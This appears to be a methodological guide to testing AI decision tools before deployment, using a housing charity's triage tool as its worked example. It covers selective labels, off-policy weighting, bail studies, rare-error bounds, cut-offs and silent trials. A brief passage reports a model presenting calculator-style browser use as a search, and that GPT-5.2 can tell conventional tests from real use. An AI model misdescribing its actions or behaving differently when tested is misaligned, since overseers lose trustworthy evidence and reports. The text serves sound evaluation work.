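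If several people make the decisions and some are more lenient than others, the lender can use the difference to test the tool. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) developed this approach for cases such as bail. Suppose the lender assigns 1,000 applicants at random to two officers. The lenient officer accepts 350 of her 500, and 42 default. The strict officer accepts 250 of his 500, and 18 default. The analyst takes the lenient officer's 350 loans, whose outcomes are all on record, and removes the 100 that the tool scores as riskiest. That leaves 250 loans, as many as the strict officer made. If only 12 of these defaulted, the tool chose the extra refusals better than the strict officer did, although with counts this small the difference could easily be chance.

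The comparison works only if applicants are assigned to officers at random, since otherwise the strict officer may have had worse applicants. The officers must also differ considerably in how strict they are. Such differences are common enough in courts. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites studies of asylum cases that found extreme variation between judges despite random assignment.

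Another limit is that the lenient officer had already turned down 150 people before the tool chose among the rest, perhaps for reasons that appear in no file, such as a conversation that made her suspicious. The result therefore describes the officer and the tool working one after the other. Rambachan and colleagues point out that it is only one value in the range of possible results for a tool that decides alone.

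### Weighting the known outcomes

Off-policy evaluation uses records produced under an old decision rule to estimate how a new rule would have performed. Its basic method, inverse propensity weighting, uses accepted applicants to represent similar applicants whom staff refused. The propensity, p(x), is the probability that staff accept an applicant whose file contains the information x. Each accepted applicant has a weight of 1/p(x), so if staff accept half of such applicants, each accepted one counts twice.

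For the N applicants whom the tool would accept, the estimated default rate is

(1/N) × Σ Aᵢ Yᵢ / p(xᵢ)

where Aᵢ is 1 if staff accepted applicant i and 0 if they refused, and Yᵢ is 1 if that applicant defaulted and 0 otherwise. Refused applicants contribute nothing to the sum, so nobody needs to know their outcomes.

Suppose the lender's 650 applicants fall into two groups by credit history.

| | Long history | Short history |
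|---|---|---|
| Tool would accept | 450 | 200 |
| Staff accepted | 400 | 100 |
| Propensity | 400/450 | 100/200 |
| Weight | 1.125 | 2 |
| Defaults on record | 24 | 16 |
| Weighted defaults | 27 | 32 |

The weighted total is 59 defaults out of 650, or 9.1%. That is higher than the vendor's 8% because staff had turned away many people with short histories, who default more often. It is still below the old 10%.

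The estimate is right only if staff refused people for reasons recorded in the file or unrelated to repayment. It assumes that 16 of the 100 refused applicants with short histories would have defaulted, as 16 of the 100 accepted ones did. If staff had noticed something in the interviews and 22 of those refused would in fact have defaulted, the tool's rate would be 10% and it would have no advantage. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise concludes that, for algorithms in general, an analyst can obtain only a range if the decision-maker saw more than the recorded data.

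Weighting also requires staff to have accepted at least some applicants of every kind. If they refused everyone without a bank account, the propensity for that group is zero and the weight cannot be calculated. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this requirement rarely holds, because the outcomes of people whom staff find very easy to refuse are never known. A propensity close to zero makes the estimate unreliable. If staff accepted two out of 100 such applicants, each counts as 50, so a single default adds 50 to the estimated number of defaults.

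Doubly robust estimation adds a second model, q(x), which predicts the default rate for each kind of file. The analyst starts from the predictions and then uses the weights to correct them:

(1/N) × Σ [ q(xᵢ) + Aᵢ (Yᵢ − q(xᵢ)) / p(xᵢ) ]

Suppose the model predicts 5% for long histories and 12% for short ones, both too low. Its predictions add up to 46.5 defaults. Accepted applicants in each group had four more defaults than predicted, and with weights of 1.125 and 2 these add 12.5, which brings the total to 59 again. The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is sound if either the propensities or the predictions are right. But neither model can include what staff noticed and never wrote down, so when such information mattered, this method fails in the same way as plain weighting.

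### Lending to some refused applicants at random

The lender can also collect the missing outcomes by lending to a small random share of the people it would otherwise refuse. Chance decides who gets these loans, so it doesn't matter what staff noticed. The lender also sets the propensity itself, so it doesn't have to estimate it.

If the lender accepts one in ten of the 150, it makes 15 extra loans. Suppose two default. Each represents ten applicants who would default, so the estimate is 20 defaults among the 150 and 60 among all 650, or 9.2%. With only 15 extra loans, the 95% interval is wide, about 6.5% to 15.5%, but much narrower than 6% to 29%. It shrinks every year that the lender continues.

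The harm from accepting some cases at random depends on what follows a wrong acceptance. A lender loses some money. The housing charity would lose only reading time if its caseworkers looked early at a random tenth of the ordinary queue. A court could hardly release defendants at random against a judge's wishes.

For such settings, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, randomise who sees the tool's advice and leave every decision to the judge. They prove that an analyst can then calculate exactly how much the advice changes the judge's error rate, even though the error rate itself remains unknown. The proof assumes that the advice affects a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if the judge told defendants their scores. For a tool deciding alone, the method still gives only a range, though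 a narrower one than the record of a single group of decision-makers would allow.

### The New York bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), a study of bail in New York City, is the best-known use of lenient deciders. Judges there decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and the outcome is on record only for those they release. The setting suits the method unusually well because cases reach judges more or less at random, the judges differ in leniency, and they were supposed to consider only a narrow risk, mainly that the defendant would fail to return to court.

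The researchers trained a model on past cases to predict that risk. They used the defendants whom lenient judges released to estimate how those jailed by stricter judges would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they repeated the calculation under several assumptions about what the judges might have seen. In the simulation, following the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. Crime in this study mostly means missed court dates. The model could also have reduced racial disparities while achieving these gains.

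According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study also found that stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than starting with the riskiest of those remaining. Judges tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to jail low-risk people whose charge was serious. Even a model that only imitated the judges' decisions did better than the judges, probably because it left out their inconsistency from case to case. Some of a tool's disagreement with staff may therefore come from inconsistency in the staff's own decisions.

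Critics asked whether the judges were mistaken or were pursuing other aims. A judge might knowingly release a risky defendant because she thinks jail is worse for the young. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, used the same data to distinguish mistakes from differing aims. For each of the 25 busiest judges, who together had heard 243,118 cases, they looked for any combination of preferences and private information that would make the judge's releases sensible. They counted a judge as mistaken only if no such combination existed.

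After correcting for testing many judges at once, the researchers found that between 20% and 32% of the judges failed this test, depending on which preferences they allowed. These judges reacted too little to differences in risk, and the largest errors all concerned defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk. For defendants in between, the researchers could not show that any judge was wrong. The test assumes that a judge's preferences depend only on the listed traits, such as age or the seriousness of the charge. A judge who considered a defendant's family situation, which the data don't include, could therefore fail it unfairly.

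This makes the case for the model narrower than the headline figures suggest. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan's *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024) found that a statistical rule improves on judges where they make systematic mistakes, but that replacing every judge has ambiguous results, which depend on how one weighs unnecessary jailing against missed court dates. Some judges also know things that a model doesn't. In another study of bail, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did at least as well.

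In Dane County, Wisconsin, by contrast, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that a widely used risk score, used alone, would have made more errors than the judge. In 943 cases in which the judge had not seen the score, it recommended cash bail 195 times when the judge released the person without payment, while the reverse happened only 89 times. Because the score was stricter than the judge, many of its errors were visible in the record, and it would often have required bail from people who went on to commit no offence. The score is a points scale built on nine factors, far simpler than the New York model, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they do mean that success with one tool is poor evidence that another will work.

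The New York figures are best read as the most the model could have achieved on cases from 2008 to 2013, before the state changed its bail rules in 2019. Reaching them would have required judges to follow the model every time, and in trials of pretrial risk scores, judges often did not follow the scores.

### When past decisions changed the outcome

A record can include the outcome of every case and still mislead, because what staff did affected those outcomes. Suppose 40 families wrote to the housing charity about a letter from bailiffs. Caseworkers phoned each family's landlord the same day, and four of the families (10%) lost their homes. Another 200 families wrote about rent arrears and waited in the ordinary queue, and 30 of them (15%) lost their homes. A tool trained on this record to predict who loses a home would rate rent arrears as a higher risk than a letter from bailiffs.

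That tool would do well in a backtest, because its ranking matches what happened. If the charity then used the ranking to order its queue, the families with letters would wait, and would lose the help that had kept their rate down to 10%. Similarly, if doctors in a hospital always treat a certain kind of patient at once, those patients rarely deteriorate, and a tool trained on their records may rate them as safe to leave untreated.

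A predictor can become more accurate because acting on its predictions harms patients. Suppose a hospital treats 100 frail and 100 robust patients, and 40 of the frail and 20 of the robust die. A tool marks the frail as high risk, and its AUC, the chance that it scores a patient who dies above one who survives (counting ties as half), is 0.62. The hospital then reserves the treatment for patients with better prospects, and without it 60 of the frail patients die instead of 40. The AUC rises to 0.71, so staff who monitored only accuracy would conclude that the tool had improved, although 20 more patients had died.

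When staff use a tool's warnings well, the record makes the tool look less accurate than it is. They treat the patients it flags, the patients recover, and the flags look like false alarms. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023), which describes Stanford's system for running models in its hospital records, discusses this problem and a related one. If a tool discourages laboratory tests with predictable results, the best evidence of its accuracy is lost, because nobody runs the tests whose results it predicted with the most confidence. Stanford's system can hide the output in a random share of cases, and evaluators can weight those cases to estimate the tool's true accuracy.

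Joshi and colleagues recommend off-policy evaluation for this problem too, before a tool is live. The formulas are the same, with "treated" in place of "accepted", and they estimate what would happen to patients if the tool changed who gets treatment. The assumptions are also the same, including the one about unrecorded information, and Joshi and colleagues warn that these may not hold in practice. A small charity can more easily test the tool against the caseworkers' judgement of how urgent each request was on the day it arrived. That judgement stays the same even if their help later succeeds.

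### When the recorded decision was wrong

Staff make mistakes, so their judgement is an imperfect standard. An organisation can replace the recorded decisions with those of an expert panel. For the charity, this might be two experienced caseworkers who judge the replay set separately, without seeing the original decisions or the tool's output. A third person settles the cases on which they disagree. If they disagree often, the panel's decisions are an unreliable standard too, and the charity should mark the disputed cases as uncertain.

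The panel must also answer the question that staff face. *Judging facts, judging norms* questions the assumption that labels recording only facts are suitable for training a model to make judgements. For example, the charity needs to decide whether someone should phone a family today. A label that records whether the request mentions a court date doesn't answer this, because a request can merit a call today without mentioning any date.

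If the panel reviews only the cases on which the tool and staff disagreed, it avoids reading all 1,200 files twice, but the tool will look more accurate than it is. Every disagreement counts as an error by the tool while the staff decision is the standard, so the panel can only remove errors from the tool's count. It can't add the mistakes that the tool shares with staff, because those are among the agreed cases, which nobody re-reads.

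In the earlier example, the charity's first tool disagreed with staff on 60 requests, and a re-reading found that eight of these were urgent and had been flagged only by the tool. Suppose the panel also reads a random tenth of the 1,110 requests that both staff and the tool had left in the ordinary queue, and finds two urgent ones among those 111. By the same weighting as before, each represents ten requests, so there were probably about 20 urgent requests that both staff and the tool missed. Suppose too that the panel confirms every request that staff had marked urgent.

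| What the panel reads | Urgent requests | Tool's recall | Staff's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 30 of 60 (50%) | 60 of 60 (100%) |
| Disagreements only | 68 | 38 of 68 (56%) | 60 of 68 (88%) |
| Disagreements and a tenth of the agreed ordinary requests | about 88 | 38 of 88 (43%) | 60 of 88 (68%) |

After the partial review, the tool appears to have improved from 50% to 56%, but the best estimate is 43%. That estimate is rough because it depends on two requests found in a sample of 111, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 27% to 54%. Even so, the whole range is below the 56% that the charity would have reported, and the sample added only 111 files to the review.

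The charity can tell whether the tool finds more urgent requests than its staff do by checking only the requests on which they disagreed. Requests that both missed count equally against both, so the staff's lead of 22 is the same whether there were 68 urgent requests or 88. To estimate how many families in urgent need would still go unnoticed, the charity also has to read some of the files on which the tool and the staff agreed.

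## Estimating the rate of rare, dangerous errors

A panel can tell the charity which urgent requests the tool missed, but some misses do far more harm than others. The most harmful errors are usually the rarest, so a test may well contain none of them. The charity then has to decide what it can conclude from a count of zero.

### Grading harm before the test

As with a gate, the charity should write down what counts as a dangerous error before anyone sees the results. It should also grade each error by the harm it could have caused, so the tool's error is just as serious even if a neighbour happened to take in the evicted family.

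| Grade | Possible harm | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | Someone loses a home or is injured | An eviction due tomorrow stays in the ordinary queue |
| Severe | Serious hardship that later help can end | A family without heating in January waits a week |
| Mild | Delay or wasted work | A caseworker reads a question about a rent form ahead of its turn |

For the charity, errors in the first two grades are dangerous. Missed requests are the obvious kind, but there are others. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, lists six categories of risk: factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security leaks, bias, instability after updates, and misuse. If the charity's tool also summarises each request, a summary that leaves out a court hearing date belongs in the first category and could lead to a family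 losing its home.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, developed a detailed scheme for grading medical advice. They started from 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist, and changed details that might identify the patient. They listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might plausibly take in these cases, and three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A model makes an error of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or lower. An error is severe if all three physicians rated the omitted action 9 or the recommended action 1, and moderate otherwise.

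The researchers tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of these errors were omissions, which are easy to overlook because an incomplete answer can look complete.

These figures describe what could happen if a doctor followed the answer as if it were complete advice. They may be somewhat high, because the automated grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. But requiring all three physicians to agree keeps the severe count low. Giving no advice could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, and this baseline may be the most useful figure for other organisations. The charity also needs a baseline, which is the number of its 60 urgent requests that would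 wait too long if caseworkers read the queue in order of arrival.

A tool can get a good average grade and still make a dangerous error in one case. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six models from 0 to 4 on 60 medical scenarios for the harm caused by what they left out. In one scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five runs and Anthropic's Opus averaged 0, although GPT-5.2 scored 0 on many other scenarios. The charity should therefore list every irreversible error separately.

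The charity should also test what happens when a colleague has made a mistake. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) put wrong next steps into the information that models received. Clinicians graded these steps on a World Health Organization scale that runs from no harm to death, which left 246 harmful ones for analysis. This let the researchers check whether models were better at resisting the most dangerous suggestions. The charity could similarly attach a volunteer's note saying "not urgent" to urgent requests.

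### What a count of zero shows

Suppose the tool misses each urgent request with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n urgent requests without a miss is (1 − p)^n. The charity looks for the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A higher miss rate would make a clean result even less likely, so this value is the upper 95% limit. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

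| Urgent requests, none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate | Shortcut 3/n | Time the charity needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 20% | 3 months |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% | 1 year |
| 299 | 1% | 1% | 5 years |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50 years |

A tool that misses one in 20 urgent requests could therefore still get a perfect score on a whole year of them. Three months of live cases rule out very little. Even if an audit of 100 cases finds no errors, it can rule out only error rates above about 3%. One audit at clinics in Kenya was this size.

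The number n must include only cases in which the error could have occurred. A vendor might report no missed emergencies in 1,200 requests and claim a limit of 0.25%, but if only 60 of those requests were urgent, the limit on the miss rate is still 4.9%. A single miss also greatly increases the number of cases needed. One miss in 60 raises the limit to 7.7%, and the charity would need 473 urgent requests in total, with no second miss, to show a rate below 1%.

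The most familiar formula for error bars is unreliable for rare errors. The formula is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate)/n), so zero misses give a range from 0% to 0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this kind of formula usually greatly understates the uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few hundred cases.

Public safety tests for language models have the same limits. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviewed eight sets of harmful prompts. Seven were large enough to show a rate of harmful answers below 1%, but none could show a rate below 0.1%, since the largest had 2,100 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to one in 1,000 prompts would have a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers on a set of 313.

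The upper limit is a cautious figure, not the best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that this caution can backfire when people use the limit in later decisions. Suppose one tool missed none of 60 urgent requests and another missed 30 of 1,000. The upper limits are 4.9% and about 4%, so a charity that compared them would pick the second tool, even though we know it misses about 3% and the first may well miss fewer.

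The paper recommends including earlier evidence in the estimate. If that evidence, perhaps from other organisations, is equivalent to 40 urgent cases without a miss, the charity can put n = 100 into the formula, and the limit falls from 4.9% to 3%. Deciding how much weight to give the evidence is difficult, and a vendor will probably give it too much weight.

### Getting more evidence from few cases

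The simplest way to get more urgent cases is to go further back in the records. Five years of records would give the charity about 300, just enough to show a miss rate below 1% if the tool misses none. The rules must not have changed over that period, and the charity can't also use these cases to tune the tool. Complaints and incident reports are worth searching too, because they may describe emergencies that staff never marked as urgent.

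Near misses are especially informative because they probably contain something easy to overlook. An example is an urgent request that a volunteer left in the ordinary queue and a caseworker caught that afternoon. A tool will miss a larger share of these than of urgent requests in general, so the charity should report them separately or weight the results for each class of case by how often it occurs in real use, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes.

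Suppose the charity gathers 100 urgent requests, half of them from people writing in a second language. The tool misses ten of those 50 (20%) and one of the other 50 (2%), so it misses 11% overall. If only a tenth of urgent requests in real use come from second-language writers, the expected miss rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. But the charity should look at the 20% first, because the average doesn't show how badly the tool serves second-language writers. An ordinary year's sample might not have revealed this, because it would contain only about six urgent requests from that group. Even if the tool missed none of them, the upper limit on the group's miss rate would be 39%.

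Some dangers may be missing from the record, so the charity has to construct cases for them. For example, someone might write to ask about a rent form and mention only in the last line that a violent former partner has found their address. The same message without that line should go to the ordinary queue. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) used this approach on a larger scale in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. They chose 28 combinations of psychiatric problem and risk and had a language model write four versions of each, from routine to emergency. A psychiatrist checked all 112 cases.

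In 23 of 415 answers (5.5%), the chatbots rated an emergency as less urgent than it was. The researchers' 95% interval runs from 1.8% to 15.9%, which takes into account that the answers came from 15 chatbots rating the same 28 cases. If the answers had been for 415 unrelated cases, the interval would run from about 4% to 8%.

Rewording cases creates the same problem. A standard approximation for n results that come in groups of m is

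effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between results in the same group. If the charity writes five versions of each of its 60 urgent requests, it has 300 results. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth about 100 separate cases, so a clean result gives a limit of 3% instead of 1%. Rewording is still worthwhile as a test of whether irrelevant details change the output. Wu and colleagues had specialists choose ten such changes for each of their 100 cases, and every model did worse on the altered versions.

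The format of a constructed test can matter as much as its content. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant, recommended care that was too slow in 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that this percentage comes from 64 responses to four case descriptions, each in 16 variants. Of the 33 failures, 28 concerned asthma, and a clinician who reviewed the cases disagreed that the asthma patients had to go to an emergency department at once.

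Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave one variant of each of the four cases to six other models.

| How the model received and answered the case | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|
| Original wording, answer by choosing a letter | 17% |
| Patient's own style, answer by choosing a letter | 21% |
| Patient's own style, answer in free text | 50% |

All the free-text failures were advice to see a doctor soon, typically the same day, which the graders had to place on a four-point scale. Many answers also included advice to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. The charity should therefore test its tool in the exact format that caseworkers will use, and read the failures before counting them.

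Running the same case again adds little evidence about other cases. When Weilnhammer and colleagues sent each message to the chatbots three times, the answers were nearly identical. Repetition is more useful for finding a request that the tool usually gets right but gets wrong once in 50 runs.

### Why an enriched set cannot show false alarms in use

An enriched test set has far more urgent cases than normal. Recall depends only on the urgent cases, so an enriched set can measure it if those cases resemble the ones in real use. It can't show how many false alarms staff will face.

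Suppose the charity tests a tool on 300 urgent and 300 ordinary requests. The tool flags 285 of the urgent ones and 30 of the ordinary ones, so 90% of its flags are correct. In a normal year there are 60 urgent and 1,140 ordinary requests. At the same rates the tool would flag 57 urgent requests and 114 ordinary ones, and only a third of its flags would be correct. The tool may also wrongly flag more or less than 10% of ordinary requests in practice if the charity filled the test set with awkward cases.

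The rarer a condition is, the more a given rate of false alarms reduces the share of positive results that are correct. *The First Positive* considers a medical test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. With no false alarms, every positive result would be correct, but with one false alarm per 13,000 healthy people, only 4.9% would be. To estimate the false-alarm rate of its tool, the charity needs to run it on a random sample of ordinary requests or, better, on every request that arrives.

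### Choosing a cut-off and passing cases to a person

Lowering the cut-off usually reduces misses but gives staff more to read. The table shows one tool at three cut-offs over a year.

| Cut-off | Urgent requests missed, of 60 | False alarms | Flags to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12 | 40 | 88 |
| Middle | 3 | 117 | 174 |
| Low | 1 | 340 | 399 |

Lowering the cut-off from high to middle finds nine more urgent requests and adds 77 false alarms, which is clearly worth it. Lowering it from middle to low finds two more urgent requests and adds 223 false alarms, which take about 19 hours a year to check at five minutes each. Ten caseworkers can probably spare that time to help two more families, but a service with a hundred times as many requests might not be able to.

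The choice depends on how much worse a miss is than a needless reading. If a miss is k times as bad, and a request has probability p of being urgent, the expected harm is p × k from leaving it unflagged and 1 − p from flagging it. The charity should therefore flag the request whenever p is above 1/(k + 1). For k = 99, that means flagging anything with more than a 1% chance of being urgent. The rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that one in a hundred requests rated at 1% is urgent.

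The psychiatric study found the same trade-off, as chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases more. Of the 786 errors, 763 were exaggerations of urgency. The chatbots ranked the cases similarly by urgency and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between categories. When the researchers shifted each chatbot's lines, accuracy improved on reworded messages without more missed emergencies. These messages covered only the same underlying cases, so an organisation would have to check its own adjustment on new ones.

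The tool can also pass uncertain cases to a person. With the cut-offs in the table, the charity could treat the 88 requests above the high cut-off as urgent and have caseworkers spend a minute on each of the 311 between high and low, 11 of which are urgent. If they recognise ten of the 11, the charity misses two urgent requests in total. The work takes about 12.5 hours a year, compared with 14.5 hours and three misses at the middle cut-off. If the caseworkers recognise only eight, the charity misses four and would have done better with the middle cut-off. It should therefore test the caseworkers' quick check as well as the tool.

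Deferral also fails if the tool shows no uncertainty about the cases it gets wrong. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked the chatbots to rate their confidence, and 95.6% of the ratings were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies. A rule that sent low-confidence cases to a person would have caught none of them. Disagreement between models from different companies may be a better signal. Wu and colleagues found that such models worked better together than models from a single company reviewing their own answers, probably because their errors overlap less. The charity could also set fixed rules, such as having a person read every request that mentions a court date, whatever its score.

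### Forecasting errors at a larger scale

Developers of large language models can test far more cases than a charity can, but their models answer many more requests in use than any test contains. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to extrapolate from test results to this larger number of requests. A request that produces a safe answer once may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one when repeated. The researchers estimated this chance for every request in the test and studied how the highest values grew as the number of requests increased.

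The method relies on a regularity from the statistics of extreme values. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a one in 1,000 chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 100 chance. Written as powers of ten, these chances are 10⁻³ and 10⁻², so the exponent, ignoring the minus sign, has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2. The researchers assume that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The exponent would then be 1.33 for the riskiest request in 10,000, which is a chance of about 5%, and 0.89 for the riskiest in 100,000, which is about 13%. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

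They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances, mostly by calculating the probability of one specific harmful answer. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is dangerous because it understates the risk.

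The forecasts covered increases of at most a thousandfold, and they depend on future requests resembling those in the test. That would not hold if people adapted their requests to get around a model's safeguards. A charity has too few cases to fit such a trend, but it can still use the first step. If it runs each of its 60 urgent requests 100 times, it may find that the tool misses one of them in eight of the 100 runs, which a single run would probably not reveal.

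OpenAI has tried a more direct method, which is close to a backtest. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. They cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After the model's release, the researchers counted the same kinds of misbehaviour in real use. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

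The replay predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases where the frequency of a kind of prohibited content changed by at least half between models. OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before, got seven right. The replay predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst error was on replies where the model used the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. The researchers traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live system, which an organisation would also need to look for in its own backtest.

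Real conversations have another advantage over artificial cases, which is that they can be harder for a model to recognise as tests. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 99% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5% of transcripts from real use. Its good behaviour in a conventional test is therefore weaker evidence of how it will behave with real users.

Even a replay on this scale cannot rule out a catastrophic failure. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it.

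## Running the tool silently on live cases

In a silent run, the tool works on new cases through the connections it would use in service. This avoids the mismatch between replay software and live system that caused most of OpenAI's large errors. Hospitals often call this a silent trial. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, also list the names silent evaluation, shadow trial and shadow evaluation. They see the shortage of evidence from the places where tools will run as a major gap in knowledge about medical AI.

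### Connecting the tool and hiding its output

The charity starts with the frozen version that passed its backtest and connects it to the inbox for new requests. The connection can damage a case without anyone noticing, for example by cutting long messages short, so it needs its own test before the run begins. *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) describes a protocol for a silent run in a 42-bed children's intensive care unit in Toronto. The model uses signals from bedside monitors to estimate the risk that a patient will get worse. The team plays old recordings through the new live system and checks that the results match those of an existing program. The charity could send 50 old requests through a test copy of its web form and compare the results with those from the backtest. If they differ by more than the usual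 variation between runs, the connection is probably at fault.

The output goes into a log that caseworkers cannot open. Each entry should record the request exactly as the tool received it, the tool's version and its output, along with the times when the request arrived, the output appeared and a caseworker made a decision. In a charity this small, the person who runs the test may also sort requests, so someone else should hold the password rather than trust that person not to look.

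The log also has to include cases for which the tool produced nothing. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe shared software that records these cases. Two institutions in New York and one in Munich used it to silently run EAGLE, a pathology tool that predicts from an ordinary stained slide whether a lung tumour has a mutation in the gene EGFR, which affects the choice of drug. The software searches for new cases on a schedule, avoids running a slide twice on the same model version, and records a failure if the model crashes. Staff can later add outside information, such as a laboratory result, to the record.

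Campanella and colleagues list failures that appear only in live running: the search may miss an eligible case, a slide may be unavailable, or a result may arrive too late to be useful. A backtest would be unlikely to reveal these, because its cases have already been gathered and nobody is waiting for the results. The paper gives no accuracy figures or failure rates, so it is evidence that the software can run in three different institutions, but not that EAGLE works well there.

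The charity should count such failures as misses. Suppose 15 urgent requests arrive in three months, and the tool receives 13 of them and flags 12. Recall is 12 out of 15, or 80%, because three urgent requests would have stayed in the ordinary queue. A vendor might report 12 out of 13, or 92%, by leaving out the two requests the tool never received. If one of the 12 flags appeared only after a caseworker had read the request, it came too late to help, and recall falls to 11 out of 15, or 73%.

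### Finding the right answer for each case

An organisation can check some tools' predictions by waiting for outcomes. In intensive care, outcomes alone can mislead, because treatment may have prevented the decline that the model predicted. Tonekaboni and colleagues therefore ask medical trainees to assess the patients. The trainees work on the unit but aren't responsible for anyone's care while they take part.

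A trainee goes to the bedside, scans a code on the bed and enters a broad estimate of the patient's risk. The screen shows the model's estimate only after the trainee has done this. Seeing the model's estimate first would pull the trainee's towards it, and the two would agree more than they should. The trainees also note what they based their judgement on, which helps the researchers find the cause when the two estimates differ widely.

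The charity can use the same kind of panel as in its backtest. Each week, the panel judges the requests that staff or the tool marked urgent, plus a random sample of the rest. At the end of the run, the charity compares the tool's output with these judgements and checks the result against its gate.

Few published silent runs seem to do this thoroughly. For *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, 2026), Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues searched for silent trials from 2015 to 2025. Of the 891 articles they found, 75 met their criteria. The great majority of the 75 reported technical measures such as AUC, precision and recall. Far fewer checked the tool's output against a verified answer at the site, and those that did varied widely in how many outputs they verified. Verification matters because AUC is only as reliable as the answers used to calculate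 it. If those answers are codes a clerk entered for billing, a high AUC shows mainly that the tool can predict billing codes.

There are no formal guidelines for silent trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). The Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI) is developing some. Its lead, Melissa McCradden, who also co-wrote the Toronto protocol, wants silent trials to become mandatory for AI tools in medicine. If regulators required them before anyone had agreed what the trials must check, hospitals could comply by just reporting another AUC.

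### How long to run

A fault in the connection may show up within days, and a month or two is enough to estimate how many requests the tool will flag each week. Estimating the miss rate takes far longer, because even three months without a miss would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 18%.

A short run can still show whether the tool is performing much worse than it did in the backtest. If the tool's recall was 95% in the backtest, for example, the charity could decide to stop if the tool misses three or more of the 15 urgent requests that arrive in three months.

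| True recall on live requests | Chance of three or more misses |
|---|---|
| 95%, as in the backtest | 4% |
| 80% | 60% |
| 50% | over 99% |

Three months of silent running would almost certainly reveal a drop to 50%, but would miss a drop to 80% four times in ten. The charity can accept this if it treats the silent run as a check on the backtest and keeps counting misses afterwards. A silent run can also continue during a pilot, as it did in a trial at Kenyan clinics, where the tool ran hidden in the comparison group.

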